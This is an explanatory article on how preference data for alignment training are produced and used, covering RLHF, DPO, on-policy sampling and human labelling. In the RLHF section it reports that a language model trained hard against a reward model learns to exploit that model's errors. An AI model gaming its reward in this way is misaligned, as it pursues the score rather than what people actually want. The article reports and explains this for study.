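# Self-generated, human and external preference data for alignment training, and whether their ranking holds as models grow

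## What preference data are and who produces them

Preference data are pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer marked. Developers use them to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that has only learned to predict text from the internet writes fluently, but it often ignores instructions, invents facts or helps with dangerous requests. Correcting these faults so that the model behaves as people want is called alignment, and preference data are one of the main tools for it.

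Researchers disagree about where preference data should come from. Some train a model on its own answers, others prefer answers from a stronger model, and many consider human judgement the standard that other sources are meant to approximate. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because researchers often experiment on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size), and the results may not hold for models many times larger. The terms are also confusing, because several of the best-known datasets are both "human data" and "model data".

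### A pair, and what a pair can teach

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Suppose a user asks how to stop a smoke alarm from chirping. One answer explains that the battery is probably low and how to replace it. The other recommends taking the alarm down and shutting it in a drawer. A labeller, meaning the person, model or rule that decides between the two, chooses the first answer and rejects the second. The pair alone doesn't show why the labeller preferred the first answer, or by how much. Both answers would stop the chirping, and a labeller instructed to favour the fastest fix might have chosen the second.

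The simpler alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and a comparison also shows the model what to avoid. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested both methods in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Learning from comparisons did much better than imitation on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarizing articles, but about the same on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests.

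### From pairs to a reward model

In practice developers use both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the resulting models' answers, four to nine at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt with a single number.

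To get from "this one is better" to a score, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. The expression $y_w \succ y_l$ means that the labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, $p$ is the probability of that choice, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. If the battery answer scores 1.5 and the drawer answer 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeller picks the battery answer. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores would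 leave this probability unchanged.

Developers train the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all the pairs, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that scores can represent people's preferences, which is convenient but somewhat false. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula leaves no room for stable cycles of this kind, because no set of scores can reproduce them.

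### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

With a reward model in hand, developers let the language model write new answers and adjust it so that the scores go up. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

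The trained model is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is its probability distribution over all possible answers. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ and answers from the trained model. The penalty is also averaged over these prompts. $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with parameters $\phi$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily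 this divergence is penalized.

The penalty is needed because a reward model predicts labellers' preferences imperfectly, and a language model trained hard against it learns to exploit its errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their preference data in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained a language model against one and scored its answers with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one.

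### Direct preference optimization

RLHF works, but it is cumbersome: the developer has to train several models and generate fresh text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their starting point is that the RLHF goal has an exact solution. The best possible model $\pi^*$ under a reward $r$ satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

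where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the troublesome term cancels. Putting the trained model in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss, a quantity to minimise, that needs only the pairs and two language models:

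$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of preference pairs. The log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$ is positive when the trained model is more likely than the reference model to give answer $y$, and negative when it is less likely. The other symbols have the same meanings as before.

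The smoke-alarm pair can illustrate one training step, with $\beta = 0.1$. The trained model starts as an exact copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose the step moves the log-ratio of the battery answer to $+2$ and that of the drawer answer to $-3$, though a real step would usually move them less. The trained model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the battery answer, and about a twentieth as likely to give the drawer answer. The quantity inside $\sigma$, called the margin, is $0.1 \times (2-(-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a labeller picks the battery answer rises from 50% to 62%. A pair's weight in the next update shrinks as its margin grows. This pair's weight drops from 0.050 to 0.038, and most of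 the update comes from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ would have given the same margin and the same loss, even though both answers would have become less likely. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the rejected answer affects the result as much as the chosen one does. DPO also takes both answers from an existing file, so who wrote them matters more directly than in RLHF, where the model being trained keeps writing new answers.

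### Prompts, generators and labellers

Anyone who builds a preference dataset must choose where the prompts come from, who writes the answers (the generator) and who decides between them (the labeller). Newspaper accounts and even research papers tend to conflate these choices. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a safety study of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, separates answer-writing from labelling. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) does too, sorting datasets by whether both answers share a source and by how the label came about. The table classifies six well-known datasets this way; "B" stands for billion parameters.

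| Generator | People label | People and AI label together | An AI model labels | A fixed rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model or close relatives | HH-RLHF (mostly 52B models); BeaverTails (Alpaca-7B) | PKU-SafeRLHF (Alpaca models of 7B and 8B) | | |
| A pool of different models | Chatbot Arena (20 models) | | UltraFeedback (17 models) | |
| A stronger model against a weaker one | | | | orca_dpo_pairs |

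The blank cells are also possible combinations. For example, Wang and colleagues had a model write several answers and a reward model pick the best and worst, a method that belongs in the top row under AI labelling.

For HH-RLHF, the dataset of Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two answers at each turn. Those asking for ordinary help picked the more helpful answer. Those trying to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) picked the more harmful one, so a developer who wants a safe model has to reverse their labels. BeaverTails, from Peking University, reuses provocative questions from earlier red-teaming work. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write several answers to each question, and more than 70 crowdworkers ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can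 conflict, since an accurate recipe for methamphetamine counts as both helpful and extremely harmful under their guidelines. Anyone using preference data therefore needs to know what the labellers were judging, which the data file may not record.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, a successor from the same university, models wrote most of the prompts as well. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 70B model wrote 63.6% of them and an uncensored 30B model another 14%, while 7B and 8B models wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues list the 70B model among the generators of answers, but the dataset's own paper, which is the better authority, lists it only as a source of prompts. The error is small, but it would matter to a reader asking whether answers from large models make for safe training.

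Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models without knowing which they are. The visitor can then vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Only a vote for one of the answers yields a preference pair. The site's purpose is to rank models, and the training data are a by-product. It had collected over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and more than three million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

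*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human labellers. It takes 63,967 prompts from public collections and has each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scores the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes scored its own answers.

The chip maker Intel released orca_dpo_pairs, a preference dataset in which nobody compared the answers. Argilla, a maker of data-labelling tools, counts 12,859 pairs in it. According to Wang and colleagues, the chosen answer always comes from GPT-4 and the rejected one from a 13B Llama model. Baselight's catalogue entry, *Intel Orca Dialogue Pairs*, names the stronger model's column "ChatGPT", so that model's exact version is uncertain, but its answer is always the chosen one. Huang and Goyal ran a test that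 indicates how often such a rule goes wrong. They paired answers from a stronger and a weaker model and used a reward model to choose between them. The reward model chose the stronger model's answer in only about 70% of pairs. If the reward model was right, the fixed rule would have mislabelled nearly a third of those pairs.

### What "human-labelled" means

In the left-hand column of the table, people judged text that models had written, which is how preference data are usually made. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from Anthropic, defines each item of its human feedback data as a prompt with "a pair of model-generated responses" and a crowdworker's label. Ouyang and colleagues also used model-written texts for the comparisons, and used the contractors' own answers for SFT.

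In some preference datasets, people also write the answers. Askell and colleagues built comparisons from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where people write answers and others vote on them, and Huang and Goyal mention datasets that pair answers from two different humans. But in most discussions, "human preference data" means human choices among machine-written options. Labellers can choose only from what the generator produces, so if both answers about the smoke alarm had been bad, the less bad one would have become the chosen answer. A reward model fitted to such data may also be unreliable on text that people wrote. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two human-written replies to a question about American elections, an honest "I don't know" and a polished, subtly false answer. The reward model strongly preferred the false one. They suggest that this happened because it had learned only from machine-written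 answers, and the human-written replies were unlike its training data.

### Self-generated, external, on-policy

Preference data are self-generated if the model being trained wrote both answers in each pair, whoever labelled them, and external if at least one answer came from another model. BeaverTails is therefore self-generated for a developer who trains Alpaca-7B, as Ji and colleagues did, and external for everyone else. Humans labelled it in either case, and because the same pair can be both self-generated and human-labelled, comparing "self-generated" with "human" data is often a badly posed question.

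In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. On-policy answers are sampled from the current version of that model, while off-policy answers come from an earlier version or another source. Self-generated data can therefore become off-policy as training proceeds. In the standard DPO recipe, the reference model generates all the answers before training begins, so they are on-policy only for the first update. By the time the log-ratios have reached $+2$ and $-3$, the trained model differs from the one that generated the pair.

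Developers can collect new preference data as their model changes. Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers newly trained models roughly every week for about five weeks, which added 22,000 comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi describe a version of DPO that alternates between generating new pairs and training on them. Some developers instead reuse a public dataset because it is cheap. If the model that generated its answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend a partial remedy, which is to fine-tune on the chosen answers first so that the reference model's output is closer to the text in the dataset. RLHF combines current and older data, since the answers scored during reinforcement learning come from the current model, while the pairs used to train the reward model may be months old and come from a different system.

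### Which model is the large one

Claims that a result "holds at scale" are ambiguous because at least four things can grow: the trained model, the generator, the labeller (where it is a model) and the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained language models of 1.3B, 6B and 175B, all with 6B reward models, partly because training a 175B reward model could be unstable. Their labellers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original 175B GPT-3. This result concerns the size of the trained model and doesn't show what a larger reward model would have done.

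Bai and colleagues fitted reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and accuracy rose fairly steadily with size. They also trained language models of many sizes, though 52B models had written nearly all the answers in the preference data. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on a wide range of standard tests, while the 13B and 52B models improved on questions posed without worked examples. The team warns in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone could lead to "erroneous conclusions" about larger ones.

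The sizes are also hard to vary one at a time. With self-generated data, the trained model is also the generator, so making it larger changes both its answers and its capacity to learn from them. With external data, a researcher can hold the generator fixed, but its strength relative to the trained model still changes as the trained model grows. The same set of answers from a 70B model is a stronger model's data when used to train an 8B model, but probably a weaker model's data when used to train a 400B model.

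## The case for training a model on its own answers

Many researchers think a model should learn from its own answers, because that is where its mistakes are. On this view, external preference pairs might teach the model something, but they won't fix a mistake that neither answer contains, and they train the model to tell apart answers it might never have written.

Ranking answers and writing them are separate skills. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a paper on evaluating alignment, argues that a test on a fixed list of answers cannot in general show how a model behaves when it writes freely, because its own answers may be unlike any on the list. Supporters of self-generated data apply the same reasoning to training.

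### How external pairs can miss a model's mistakes

Suppose a model has four possible answers to the question about the chirping smoke alarm. Usually it wrongly recommends holding down the test button until the noise stops. Sometimes it gives a short, correct answer about the battery. Very rarely, it gives a detailed answer about the battery or recommends putting the alarm in a drawer.

A developer could train this model on an external pair, with the detailed battery answer chosen and the drawer answer rejected. As in the earlier example, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two log-ratios move to $+2$ and $-3$. Or the developer could sample two of the model's common answers and have a labeller choose the short battery answer over the test-button answer. The table compares the results if both kinds of training reach the same margin, 0.5, and nothing else changes the balance between the remaining answers.

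| Answer | Before training | After the external pair | After the model's own pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold down the test button (wrong) | 70% | 63.5% | 1.6% |
| Short battery answer | 28% | 25.4% | 96.4% |
| Detailed battery answer | 1.5% | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| Put the alarm in a drawer (wrong) | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.5% |

The DPO loss is 0.474 in both cases, so a developer watching it would see no difference. But training on the external pair mostly suppressed a mistake the model hardly ever made, and barely reduced the common one.

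In real models, training on one pair also changes the probability of related answers, so a model that learns to avoid the drawer answer may also become less likely to give the test button answer. External pairs work when their effect spreads in this way. The case for self-generated data is that the developer doesn't have to rely on that spread.

In on-policy sampling, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a labeller picks a better and a worse one, and the developer trains the model on these pairs before sampling again. If a good kind of answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, five samples will include it for about 5% of prompts. Once training has raised that chance to 10%, the share rises to about 41%. Good answers therefore become easier to find and reinforce, while the rejected answers show the mistakes the model still makes.

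### Early evidence from small models

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made an early, systematic case for this approach. They mainly varied how recent the training answers were, by changing how many the model writes in each round of sampling. When it writes many at once, it is soon training on answers from an outdated version of itself.

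They began with a toy problem in which each answer was a string of ten symbols with a known score. The starting model rarely produced the best answers in one version of the problem and often produced them in the other. Fresh samples helped in both, but stale ones did much less damage when good answers were common. The same pattern appeared when they trained language models to write answers of a certain length. Fresh samples helped when the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model seldom wrote, but made little difference when the reward favoured answers of average length.

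They also trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. Two reinforcement learning methods scored higher with fresher samples. In the toy and length experiments, an on-policy version of DPO beat ordinary DPO where the best answers were rare.

Fresh answers helped even though the reward model that scored them had learned from the same old pairs that ordinary DPO uses. The improvement came from applying the old judgements to the model's current answers, without any new human judgements.

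Tajwar and colleagues also found that training on fixed pairs can shift probability to answers outside those pairs. In a toy problem, they sampled both answers in each pair from the starting model. With many prompts, the chosen answers became less likely as well as the rejected ones, and other answers became more likely. Pythia-1.4B showed a similar decline on AlpacaFarm. But when a 7B Mistral model was trained on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more likely, perhaps because answers from different models are easier to tell apart. So the problem also affects old self-generated pairs, and external pairs don't always have it. Continuing to sample from the model gives some protection, because if a bad answer becomes more likely, the model starts to write it and the labeller can reject it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise says that online preference training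 exposes ranking failures that fixed comparisons hide.

These experiments support fresh answers over stale ones more strongly than they support self-generated data over external data, because most of the comparisons don't test a model's own answers against those of a stronger model.

### What the coverage theorem proves

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematical guarantee for on-policy DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. The guarantee depends on coverage, a measure of how well one model's answers show the differences that matter for training toward another model.

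In their main setting, a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called features, describes each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The models have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

where the parameters $\theta$ set how far each feature raises or lowers an answer's probability. The target is $\pi^*$, the exact solution to the RLHF goal, with parameters $\theta^*$. For any model $\pi$, the covariance matrix $V(\pi)$ records how much the features vary among its answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

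$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\; V(\pi)$$

This means the variance of any combination of features is at most $C$ times as large under the target as under $\pi$. A larger $C$ is worse. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer mentions the battery. If the target mentions it half the time, the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If the current model mentions it 1% of the time, the variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, and $C$ is about 25. Most pairs from the current model would contain no battery answer, so the model would learn nothing about batteries from them.

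Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage among all models within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues show that if round $k$ starts within distance $r_k$, then training on $n$ freshly sampled and labelled pairs brings the model, with high probability, within

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}}$$

where $A$ collects the remaining factors, such as the number of features. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and the next distance smaller still.

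An example shows how quickly this compounds. Suppose the formula is exact, $C(r)$ equals the paper's crude bound $e^{2r}$, and the model starts at distance 3, where $C$ is about 403. With a batch size that makes $A/n = 1/403$, three rounds reduce the distance from 3 to 1, then to 0.14, then to 0.057. Drawing all three batches from the starting model would reduce it only to 0.58, and reaching 0.057 that way would take about 308 batches.

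In general, let $R$ bound the starting distance and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance the developer wants to reach. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{fixed}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

When the dataset is fixed, poor coverage multiplies the full amount of data needed to reach a given precision, but with on-policy data it multiplies only a logarithmic term. For some combinations of starting model and target, no method using fixed data can beat this worst-case bound.

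The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with no systematic errors by the labeller. It also assumes that the target belongs to the simple family above, whose features stay fixed, whereas a neural network's features change during training. The target's answers must vary in every feature direction, and coverage must worsen in a fairly regular way with distance. The comparison of sample sizes also assumes that $\beta$ is about $1/R$.

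"Fixed" here means sampled once from the starting model, so the standard DPO recipe counts as fixed even though its data are self-generated. For pairs from another generator, $C(R)$ is replaced by that generator's coverage, which could be better or worse. The theorem therefore supports repeated sampling but doesn't establish whether a model's first batch should be its own. Kim and colleagues even propose drawing half of each batch from a collection built in advance to vary in the most informative directions. In theory, this removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds.

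They also tested ordinary on-policy DPO on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 31.97% before DPO. Three passes over fixed pairs raised it to 41.26%, while three on-policy rounds gave 39.83%, 43.16% and 45.44%, so on-policy training overtook training on fixed pairs only in the second round. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model trained on fixed pairs scored slightly higher, 57.16 to 55.54.

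### Choosing two answers out of hundreds

A developer who samples from one model must also decide which answers to pair. A common recipe takes five answers per prompt and pairs the best with the worst, as scored by a reward model. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that taking more samples can produce a worse model, even though the best of 200 answers is usually better than the best of five. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.75% on AlpacaEval and reached 45.23% with five samples per prompt, but only 43.11% with 200 and 42.01% with 400.

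To find out why, they scored 200 answers to each prompt and calculated the mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They then selected seven answers per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores nearest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. They trained four starting models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models.

The resulting rule still uses the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one but takes the rejected answer from near $\mu - 2\sigma$, where answers are poor but not the worst. With this rule, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.12% with 200 samples and 49.09% with 400. When the budget is limited, Xiao and colleagues use the best answer in the full set as the chosen one and approximate $\mu - 2\sigma$ with the lowest-scoring of five random answers.

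The sweet spot looks fairly wide for this model. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five falls on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, and rejecting an answer near $\mu - \sigma$ gave 47.79%, almost as good. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rule raised the result only from 33.49% to 34.23%. The explanation is also unsettled. The most extreme pairs produced the lowest training loss but a worse model, which suggests overfitting. But the mathematical argument in *Finding the Sweet Spot* puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the log-ratios.

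Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, applied the rule to seven European languages, using 64 samples per prompt and a reward model trained on English preferences. On standard tests, self-generated pairs improved a 9B model in 10 of 14 settings and a 3B model in 11 of 14. When they trained the 9B model on the 3B model's answers instead, its largest gain fell from 3.6 points to 1.7. They conclude that the source of the answers matters more than their quality, but the experiment can't separate the two because the outside answers also came from a smaller model.

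Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from repeated sampling. On Danish tasks, fixed self-generated pairs improved the 9B model's score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed it by no more than 0.2 points. They suspect that continued training against the same reward model amplifies that reward model's biases. The coverage theorem rules out this problem by assuming that the labels are sound. This was a single test in one language, and the online runs used only 16 samples per prompt.

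### When good answers are out of reach

All of these methods depend on the model sometimes producing a good answer. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being good, 200 samples will include a good answer for about 0.02% of prompts, and the labeller will almost always be choosing between bad answers. The coverage theorem has the same limit, because its first batch must be roughly as large as $C(R)$, which can grow exponentially with the distance to the target.

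Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, showed how much this matters. They trained several models on either their own answers or UltraFeedback's, and used the same small preference model to label both sets of answers. The table gives the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Starting score | Own answers | External answers |
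|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59% | +9.45 | +3.14 |
| Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | 8.12% | +5.58 | +12.65 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a first round on external answers | 20.77% | +12.51 | +3.00 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.81% | −1.60 | +0.16 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained extensively, improved most when trained on its own answers. Zephyr at first gained more than twice as much from external answers as from its own, but after one round its own answers helped more. Sun and colleagues infer that a weak model first needs varied examples of what people like and can refine its own answers once it produces good ones often enough.

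One test for choosing a source takes little compute. The preference model compares the model's own answers with the external ones, and the model is then trained on whichever set wins more often. This picked the better source in most of the reported experiments. It failed for a Zephyr model that had already been trained on its own answers. The test favoured another round of self-generated answers, but external answers gave a gain of 8.52 points, compared with 5.46 for the model's own.

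### Open-ended tasks and mixed data

Even for a capable model, the better source can depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, either on answers sampled from the model before this training or on answers from UltraFeedback, and broke down the AlpacaEval results by type of question. Training on the model's own answers scored 5.72 points higher on mathematics and 7.02 higher on coding, while training on external answers scored 2.85 points higher on creative writing and 3.29 higher on personal recommendations. Across all questions the two nearly tied, at 27.28% for the model's own answers and 27.87% for external ones.

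One plausible reason is that a model may find the correct answer to a mathematics problem in a few attempts, whereas its attempts at a story tend to resemble each other, even though many different stories would be good. UltraFeedback offers more variety because its responses come from a pool of models.

Li and Khashabi then combined the two sources in equal parts, keeping the total number of pairs the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose to 29.41%. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model whose only post-training was SFT, reached 20.64%, compared with 15.17% on its own answers and 14.23% on external ones. Their headline result is an average gain of 6.03 points over the single sources across UltraFeedback and a second dataset, but the published scores give that figure only for Tülu. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 3.0 points.

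They also tried to get more varied answers from Llama alone. Sampling more randomly gave at most 26.94%, and asking the model for different answers gave 21.41%. The answers became more varied, but many were worse.

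## The case for human judgement

Nearly all the experiments on self-generated data relied on a reward model or an AI judge to pick the better answers. Supporters of human labelling ask how anyone can know that these picks are correct. They argue that the only check is to compare them with people's choices, because preference training is supposed to make a model behave as people want. On this view, every other labeller is a substitute for human judgement, and a developer who stops checking the substitute against people's choices can't tell when it goes wrong.

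Even advocates of AI labels use human labels to justify them. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, defends its AI labels by comparing them with human labels on 300 prompts. Different AI labellers agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. But AI labellers can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human labels.

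Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to help most when people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. For example, people can judge whether a story is engaging, but there is no automatic test for that as there is for whether code runs.

The weak point in the case for human judgement is that developers can't observe what people want. They collect choices between two texts, usually made by paid workers following instructions.

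### How developers collect human labels

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI recruited the contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. They screened candidates on how often they agreed with researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, and on the quality of their own replies to delicate prompts. Those who passed rated each answer from 1 to 7, then ranked the whole set, and could raise difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors, and with their own, since they wrote the instructions.

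Anthropic was less strict with HH-RLHF. It invited US-based workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, identified about 20 who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and assessed them mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. It hired others on Upwork after similarly light vetting. The company largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of checking.

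More recent projects include many more checks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip maker Nvidia. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. Each prompt came with answers from two of 17 models. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a six-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and gave written reasons. They could search the web but couldn't use language models.

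That adds up to at least 120,000 human judgements. OpenAI had kept costs down by paying for only one label on most of its comparisons.

### What agreement rates imply about noise

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have produced the agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, on some 320 comparisons, against the 50% expected by chance.

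A simple model turns these figures into error rates. Suppose each pair has one right label, and each labeller independently finds it with probability $q$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% gives $q \approx 0.84$, so about 16% of single labels are wrong. A majority vote among three such labellers would reduce the error rate to about 7%. For HH-RLHF, the same calculation gives a crowdworker error rate of about 25% if researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate, or 37% if the researchers were always right.

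Random errors do less damage than these numbers suggest. Suppose they flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. If labellers would otherwise choose the better answer with probability $p$, the data will show it winning with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.16$, a 100% preference becomes an 84% preference. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the better answer is still preferred more often. A reward model fitted to enough of these labels will give the two answers closer scores but keep them in the right order.

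The assumption that each pair of answers has one right label is doubtful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions, which developers should fix, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience, which they should record. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators clearly disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers read, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while factual or other errors did in only 14% and 24%. For example, one person may want a quick fix for a smoke alarm and another an explanation, and neither is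 mistaken. But reward models trained on these labels favoured one answer about as decisively when people had disagreed as when they had agreed.

Published agreement figures can also overstate how much annotators agreed. Weighted kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The figure for HelpSteer3-Preference is 0.890, but Nvidia calculated it after keeping only the three labels per pair that agreed best and discarding pairs where even those three differed by more than two points.

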